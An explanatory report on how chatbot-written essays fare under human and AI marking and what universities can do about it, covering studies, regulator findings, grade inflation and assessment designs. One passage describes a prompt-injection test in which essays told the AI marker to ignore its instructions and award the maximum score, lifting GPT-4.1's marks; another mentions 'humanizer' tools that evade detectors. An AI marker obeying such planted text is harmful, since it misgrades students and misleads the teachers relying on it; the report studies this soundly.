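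The study of 608 assignments found no sign that university markers strongly favoured elaborate sentences, which is somewhat reassuring because a sample that large should have revealed such a preference. They did give higher marks to longer and more informative work with a richer vocabulary, but those features may reflect knowledge as well as style. The study can't show that the quality of the argument explained the remaining differences in marks.

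None of the 761 texts was known to be a chatbot essay, though students may have used a chatbot for some of the Manchester coursework. The study therefore did not test whether machine markers reward fluent chatbot prose, though it gives a reason to expect that they do.

### Fifty bioscience essays marked by ChatGPT

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, looked at individual criteria, which the Cambridge-led study did not report. They took 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words from spring 2024, chosen to cover a wide range of marks. ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant scored each essay on seven criteria, and the researchers combined the scores using the course's own weights. They repeated this under four conditions:

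- the essay and the marking criteria only
- the same materials, but with all the essays one after another in a single chat
- with human marks added as a guide
- with human marks and written feedback added.

The human markers' average was 66.1, and the chatbots' averages ranged from 3.6 marks below this to 7.3 above. Those differences could look acceptable to a department that checked only averages. For individual essays, a chatbot's overall mark could be as much as 24 below the human mark or 21 above it. The chatbots' marks were even more compressed than in the Cambridge-led study. According to the researchers' statistical model, an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from a chatbot, and one with a human mark of 80 would get about 67. Showing the chatbots human marks and feedback improved their marking only modestly and inconsistently.

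Chatbot marks exceeded human marks by the most on content, where ChatGPT-4o gave an average of 16 marks more when it read the essays in a single chat. They fell furthest below human marks on presentation, where ChatGPT-4o gave 8 fewer when it had only the essay and criteria. A chatbot that rewarded only polish would be unlikely to mark presentation so low. The high marks for content are still a problem, because an essay with thin content could score well on that criterion.

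Kay and colleagues acknowledge that each essay had only one human marker, so some of the disagreement may be due to human error. GPT-5.1 Instant is also noticeably weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### The Estonian essays with full marks

Karjus and colleagues report what looks like the best result yet for chatbot essays. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, for 20 essays of 400 words in Estonian on freedom of speech, hate speech and minorities. Nineteen got the full 27 marks and the other got 26. The 764 final-year pupils in a national trial exam averaged 13.95, about half marks.

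But GPT-4.1 also marked the 20 essays, and no human marker saw them. The pupils' average came from two human markers per essay. When GPT-4.1 marked the pupils' essays with the same prompt, it gave them an average of 18.2. The 13-mark gap therefore shrinks by about a third when both groups have the same marker.

The other two thirds could mean that GPT-4.1 wrote much better essays, and its essays probably were more correct and better organised than those of many pupils. But it had a big advantage, because its prompt turned the marking criteria into instructions, and the same model then marked the essays against those criteria. It may also have given higher marks to prose that resembled its own. The pupils were sitting a trial exam, and a few wrote only a title or a poem.

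GPT-4.1 didn't pull these marks towards the middle, probably because of the scale. The model scored each of nine qualities from 0 to 3, and a competent essay can reach 3 out of 3 far more easily than 100 out of 100.

The result shows that GPT-4.1 can write an essay that meets the criteria as GPT-4.1 interprets them. It is weak evidence of the mark an Estonian teacher would give. To learn that mark, the researchers would have to mix the 20 essays with pupils' work and give them to the exam's usual markers.

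In another test, Karjus and colleagues showed that a machine's mark can differ greatly from the quality of the essay. They took 100 essays by younger pupils and added a sentence to each telling the marker to ignore its instructions and award the maximum score. GPT-4.1 gave these versions an average of 6.4 more marks out of 27 than the originals. The prompt had no protection against such tricks, and a human marker would have spotted the sentence at once.

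### Clear prose as part of quality

Some marks for good prose are deserved. Marking criteria include writing because a reader has to be able to follow the essay, and a department that wants its graduates to write well has good reason to reward it. Poor language can also damage the argument. One student in Herbold's sample confused "competition" with "cooperation", and a marker could fairly give that student a lower score for logic.

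A longer essay may contain more evidence or just more words. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) notes that length also strongly influences human judgments of quality, and that researchers disagree about whether this is a bias or a fair response to better writing.

Fluent prose has also been a reasonable clue to a student's knowledge. Rezaei and Lovorn concede that successful students are usually skilled writers too, and that their experiment deliberately reversed this pattern. Fluency is a much less reliable clue with a chatbot, which can describe the wrong fight in *Beowulf* as smoothly as the right one.

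This defence of clear prose justifies a high score for language and some of the credit for structure and argument. It doesn't justify 8.65 out of 15 for citations in an essay that has none. It also doesn't help a student who has read the sources and answered the question but loses marks for understanding because of spelling mistakes.

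## What the findings mean for assessment

An assessment is valid to the extent that its marks justify the conclusions people draw from them. If a student gets 68 for an essay on compulsory voting, a teacher or an employer should be able to conclude that the student can read political science, take a position and defend it. That conclusion assumes that the student did the reading and made the argument.

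Using an essay to assess a student assumes that the student wrote it. That assumption is false for a chatbot essay, whatever its quality, so a teacher learns no more about the student from a fair mark of 45 than from a fair mark of 75. High marks still matter because students would have little reason to submit chatbot essays if the essays always failed.

When a chatbot wrote a student's essay, even an accurate mark can be useless as evidence about the student, so better marking can't solve this problem. Stricter criteria may still correct marks that are too high because fluent prose made the marker overrate the argument.

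How much a chatbot's help undermines the mark on an essay depends on what the course is testing. Correcting the grammar of a history essay does little damage to the mark, but the same correction would ruin a Spanish composition as a test of Spanish. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* argues that the gap between handing in work and understanding it is older than AI, and reports that nearly half of students worry about what their grades really reflect.

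### What the English regulator found

The Office for Students (OfS), which regulates higher education in England, studied the problem with Advance HE between June and September 2026. *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector* (McVitty, 2026) reports that the researchers heard from 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions through round tables, workshops, "listening events" and interviews.

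The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) concludes that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments "to a high standard" without showing the knowledge and skills the assessments are meant to test. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that interviewees described classmates who finished assessed work in minutes and got marks similar to those of students who worked unaided. In QAA's *New research reveals the variability of policies practices and student experience*, one student found it disheartening to work hard on something and then hear that a friend had needed four minutes, and another feared that lecturers would start to mark everyone against the standard set by AI.

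These are people's accounts, and the researchers did not mark any scripts. A student who says a friend got a good mark for four minutes' work may be right, but may not know how long the friend took. "A high standard" therefore can't be converted into a degree class. The finding is still believable because it agrees with the blind tests, including the one at Reading, where markers missed nearly all the GPT-4 scripts.

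The regulator now expects universities to design assessments that reliably show what students have achieved. It says secure assessments, which are designed to keep AI out, "will often be the most effective". It also welcomes assessments that use AI in realistic ways, provided they still measure the student's knowledge and skills. If a university does not meet this expectation, the regulator can attach conditions to its registration, fine it or suspend some of its funding.

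Some press reports presented this as a call to bring back exams. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) says the regulator is urging universities to consider in-person and closed-book exams. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, objects that the regulator's report uses the word "traditional" only once, in a brief reference to a list of secure assessments from the University of Melbourne. McVitty finds the conclusions fairly obvious and says that advice on how to act on them would have been more useful, since most universities are trying to do so without a roadmap or much money.

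### Grades before and after ChatGPT

If students are getting better marks by using chatbots, the effect should be visible in grades. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) examines this at a large, selective public university in Texas that publishes the grades for each course. The study follows the 319 courses that ran every autumn from 2018 to 2025 with more than 20 students, covering about 507,000 enrolments.

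Chirikov had a language model list the tasks in each course's syllabus from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. He calls the share of tasks that involve writing or coding the course's exposure to AI. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.24, nearly all of it from writing. His main equation, in simplified form, is:

share of A grades = course effect + year effect + β × exposure (from 2023 onwards)

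The course effect accounts for lasting differences between courses, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected all of them. With both included, β measures how much more the share of As rose in courses with more writing and coding. Chirikov estimates this at 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way.

Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* (2026) reports a 13-point rise in the share of As in "AI exposed" courses, which makes the effect sound larger than it was for most students. That figure compares a course whose tasks are all writing or coding with a course that has none. For a course with average exposure, the equation gives about 3 points, or three extra As per 100 students. Across all 319 courses, the average share of As rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025.

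Rising grades could also mean that students were learning more. To test this, Chirikov compared courses where homework counted for more than 30% of the grade (the median) with the rest. Exposure made almost no difference where homework counted for less (1.7 points, well within the margin of error), but the effect was 16 points larger where it counted for more. If students had become better writers, or if stronger students had moved into these courses, grades should also have risen where exams counted for more. The share of tasks that were oral presentations didn't predict any change in grades, and Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026) reports that grades stayed flat in sculpture and laboratory courses.

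Chirikov has no data on who used a chatbot, and his homework category includes projects and take-home quizzes as well as essays. Chatbots may also have taught students something that shows up in homework but not in exams. He studied only one university, although he cites an Israeli study that found grades rose similarly in courses with take-home assessment. Even so, the homework comparison is hard to explain unless chatbots did some of the graded work. The extra As mostly replaced A-s and B+s, and the share of Ds and Fs did not change noticeably, so there is no sign that chatbots helped many failing students pass.

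### Marking argument and sources more strictly

The easiest response is to change the marking criteria. Chatbot essays have tended to do worst on argument and sources, so giving these more weight should lower their marks, as in the invented example, where the mark fell from 64 to 58.

Stricter marking criteria would be useful even if no students used chatbots, because they reward what most courses are supposed to teach. Markers can also apply them without accusing anyone of using a chatbot.

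The main drawback of stricter marking criteria is the extra time they take. If a marker spends five minutes checking each of three sources per essay, a batch of 60 essays takes 15 hours longer. Giving more weight to argument could also make marks less consistent, since markers often disagree about it. Stricter criteria make marks reflect the quality of an essay more accurately, but they can't show whether the student did the thinking, because students with weak arguments lose just as many marks as chatbots do.

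### Tasks tied to the course

Teachers can also ask about things that only their students have seen, such as a seminar debate, a local archive or a comparison between two assigned readings. Chatbot answers failed only one question in the Open University's tests, and it was of this kind.

Basing essay questions on course readings, lectures and seminar discussions catches students who paste in only the question. It works much less well against students who upload the readings and lecture notes. One historian gave Claude Fable 5 a folder of books and got a paper worth an A. A seminar discussion is harder to upload, but a student with a recording or good notes can do it. Teachers also have to write new questions and marking guidance every year, because old answers circulate.

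Tasks tied to the course are still better than general ones for teaching. A student who has to apply Kuhn to last week's laboratory class will probably learn more than one who has to summarise Kuhn.

### Tasks that chatbots do badly

Some teachers look for tasks that chatbots can't do. This is difficult because chatbots' known weaknesses depend on the prompt and the model, and both can change faster than a university can change its assessments.

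More detailed prompts greatly improved ChatGPT's answers to Robin's take-home questions. On most political issues, GPT-4o mini took the side that the prompt specified. Web search has made real references easier to get, and current models can solve physics problems that GPT-4 could not.

A teacher who tests a question by typing it into a free chatbot learns very little about what a determined student could produce with a stronger model and the reading list. The results also go out of date. If a department approves a task in spring for use the following winter, the models it was tested on will probably have been replaced by then.

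The chatbot faults that teachers would design tasks to expose, such as description without analysis, are also common among weaker students. A task too hard for a chatbot may therefore be too hard for them. That may be acceptable in a final-year course, but in a first-year course the task would mostly measure how well prepared students were when they arrived.

Practical tasks, such as an interview or a classroom observation, are secure only if someone checks that the student was there. A chatbot can't observe a class, but it can write a convincing report of a visit that never took place.

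### Drafts and notes

Igor B. Martins, writing in Times Higher Education, advises teachers to have students show more of how they wrote and made decisions. Goldbach makes the fullest case for this. A student who works on an essay for six weeks leaves a series of drafts, including one in which the argument fails and has to be rebuilt. He thinks students learn by working through these drafts, and that the drafts distinguish a student who used AI to check syntax from one who pasted in an essay.

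Goldbach founded a company that sells software for documenting the writing process, and he reports no test of whether markers can tell real drafts from generated ones. His claim that AI tools produce only a finished text is out of date, since Claude Opus 5.5 kept detailed research notes in Poy's experiment. A student could submit notes like these as their own, or ask a chatbot for a clumsy first draft and two improved versions. Software that records typing is harder to get around, though a student can retype a chatbot's text.

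Drafts are probably more valuable for teaching than for security. A teacher who reads a plan in week three can point out that it has no thesis while the student still has time to find one. But reading and commenting on a plan and a draft for each of 60 students could easily take longer than marking the essays. Some good writers also work out most of an essay in their heads and would have to fake the plans and drafts.

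### An oral defence

In an oral defence, the student answers questions about the submitted essay. The examiner might ask why the essay relies on Australian data, what the second source found, or what would change the student's mind. A student who never read the second source will struggle to explain what it found, even if the chatbot summarised it well.

Questioning students about their essays gives more direct evidence of understanding than any of the changes to written work. It does not fully establish who wrote the essay, since a student can study a chatbot essay until they can defend it. That student has at least acquired the knowledge tested in a subject course, but in a writing course their answers don't show whether they can write.

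A 15-minute oral defence for each of 200 students takes 50 hours, or 100 with two examiners. Reading 200 essays of 3,000 words once takes about 43 hours at the pace the SOAS union officer assumed, so the defences would at least double the work. Examining only a sample takes less time, but if examiners choose students they suspect, they may choose nervous or unusual students more often.

Goldbach objects that oral exams favour people who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. They can be especially hard for students with a stammer, severe anxiety or limited spoken English. They also end anonymous marking, because the examiner can see and hear the student. Sending students the questions a few minutes ahead, or letting them consult the essay, would reduce the advantage of thinking quickly. It would be sensible to use the conversation to confirm the essay's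 mark, and to give no marks for eloquence.

### Permitted AI use with a critique

A teacher can ask students to use a chatbot and criticise the result, instead of trying to keep chatbots out. Howell's class at Elon University did this in 2023. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes a wider version at the University of Bath, a "two lane model" in which an assessment must either take place in a closed, AI-free environment or assume that students will use AI.

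The second lane allows all students to use chatbots, so it needs no ban. The House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) notes that universities find bans hard to enforce, and HEPI's *AI, assessment and belonging* (2026) reports that students are unsure what their courses allow and worry about being accused of cheating. Allowing everyone to use a chatbot would remove much of that uncertainty. Students also want to learn to use AI well, because they expect employers to ask for it.

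But a chatbot can write the critique too. The exercise at Elon worked partly because ChatGPT's faults in 2023 were easy to find. A newer model makes fewer obvious errors, and a student may need to know a subject as well as Poy knows Argentine labour history to see what is wrong with its essay. The critique then tests students who do it themselves more rigorously, but it also gives others more reason to have a chatbot do it. Chirikov also points out that some students have access to better tools than others, so marks may partly reflect who paid for a better model. An unsupervised critique is a good exercise, but a university needs other evidence before it certifies what a student can do alone.

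### Detection software

Detection software estimates the probability that a machine wrote a text. Much of its appeal is that it is quick and cheap and would let universities keep their current assessments.

The best-known error rate comes from a 2023 test of seven popular detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers of English. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of this human writing as AI-generated, according to Goldbach, who has a commercial interest in the failure of detectors. Many detectors look for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary. The test is too old to give a reliable error rate for current software, but it shows a risk that universities have to rule out before they use any detector.

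Even a much better detector would wrongly flag some honest students. The House of Lords Library reports a 2026 survey in which 12% of students said they used AI-generated text directly. Suppose 24 of 200 students hand in such text and the detector catches 80% of them, or about 19. The table shows how many of the other 176 students the detector would flag at three error rates.

| Honest work wrongly flagged | Honest students flagged | All students flagged | Share of flagged students who are honest |
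|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 21 | 8% |
| 5% | 9 | 28 | 31% |
| 61% (the 2023 test) | 107 | 127 | 85% |

A detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest work would flag nine students in a group of 180 who wrote their own essays. If it also correctly flagged 20 students who used a chatbot, nearly a third of the flagged students would have done nothing wrong. The 5% is also an average, and the error rate can be higher for some students. If most of those nine were non-native writers, and non-native writers were a small minority of the group, the detector would be wrongly flagging them at a rate well above 5%.

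When a detector flags an essay as written by a chatbot, neither the student nor the university can easily prove who wrote it. In a plagiarism case, the marker can show the copied passage and its source, but a detector gives only a number. The regulator concluded in 2026 that detectors do not identify AI use consistently and reliably, and Indiana University's Kelley School of Business doesn't approve them because they are "highly unreliable". Students can also run a chatbot essay through a "humanizer", a program that varies the wording to avoid detection. Careless students are the most likely to be caught, but detectors also flag some students who never used a chatbot.

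Trained markers are not a safe substitute, since those at the Open University wrongly suspected many more real students after their training.

### Supervised exams or long essays

Supervised writing is arguably the most secure form of assessment. If students write in a room without internet access and are properly supervised, the teacher knows who produced the text, however good chatbots become. Chirikov's results support this indirectly, since exposure to AI made little difference to grades in courses that relied less on homework. Supervision also protects students who do their own work from having to compete with those who don't.

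Universities have to pay for exam rooms, invigilators and perhaps locked-down computers. A stronger objection to exams is that nobody can find a question, read 15 sources, abandon a bad thesis and build a better one in two hours, so an exam can't test whether a student is able to do this. Chirikov himself argues against moving everything to exams, because that would narrow what universities measure and teach. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), Kelly Coate, the provost of Richmond American University London, calls in-person exams a poor test of students' skills.

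Markers also can't do most of their usual checking of sources in an exam, because students writing from memory can't give page references. A department that replaced its research essays with exams would know who wrote every answer, but it would no longer test how well students use sources, which is one of the main things an essay is meant to test.

Inclusion is a reason both for and against unsupervised essays. Time limits disadvantage students who write slowly, have a disability or work in a second language. Extra time, rest breaks and keyboards reduce this disadvantage but do not remove it. Unsupervised essays give these students the time they need, and the regulator notes that AI may particularly help some of them to learn. Such essays also suit students with jobs or children. But they are hardly inclusive if those who do their own work get lower marks than classmates who handed in a chatbot's,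 or are falsely accused because of a detector's result.

One compromise is to keep the long essay and add a short supervised task about it. After several weeks of research, the student could spend an hour answering an unseen question, such as how the essay's argument would change if one of its main sources were wrong. This takes less staff time than individual conversations and suits people who think better in writing. A student could still prepare by studying a chatbot's essay, so the task would be a better test of understanding than of authorship.

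A department also has to decide how much each kind of work counts towards the degree. Suppose one student gets 45 in supervised exams and 68 for chatbot essays, while another gets 58 in exams and 75 for honest research essays. Raising the weight of exams from 50% to 80% cuts the first student's average from 56.5, a lower second, to 49.6, a third. It also cuts the honest student's average from 66.5 to 61.4, a loss of about five marks compared with the first student's seven.
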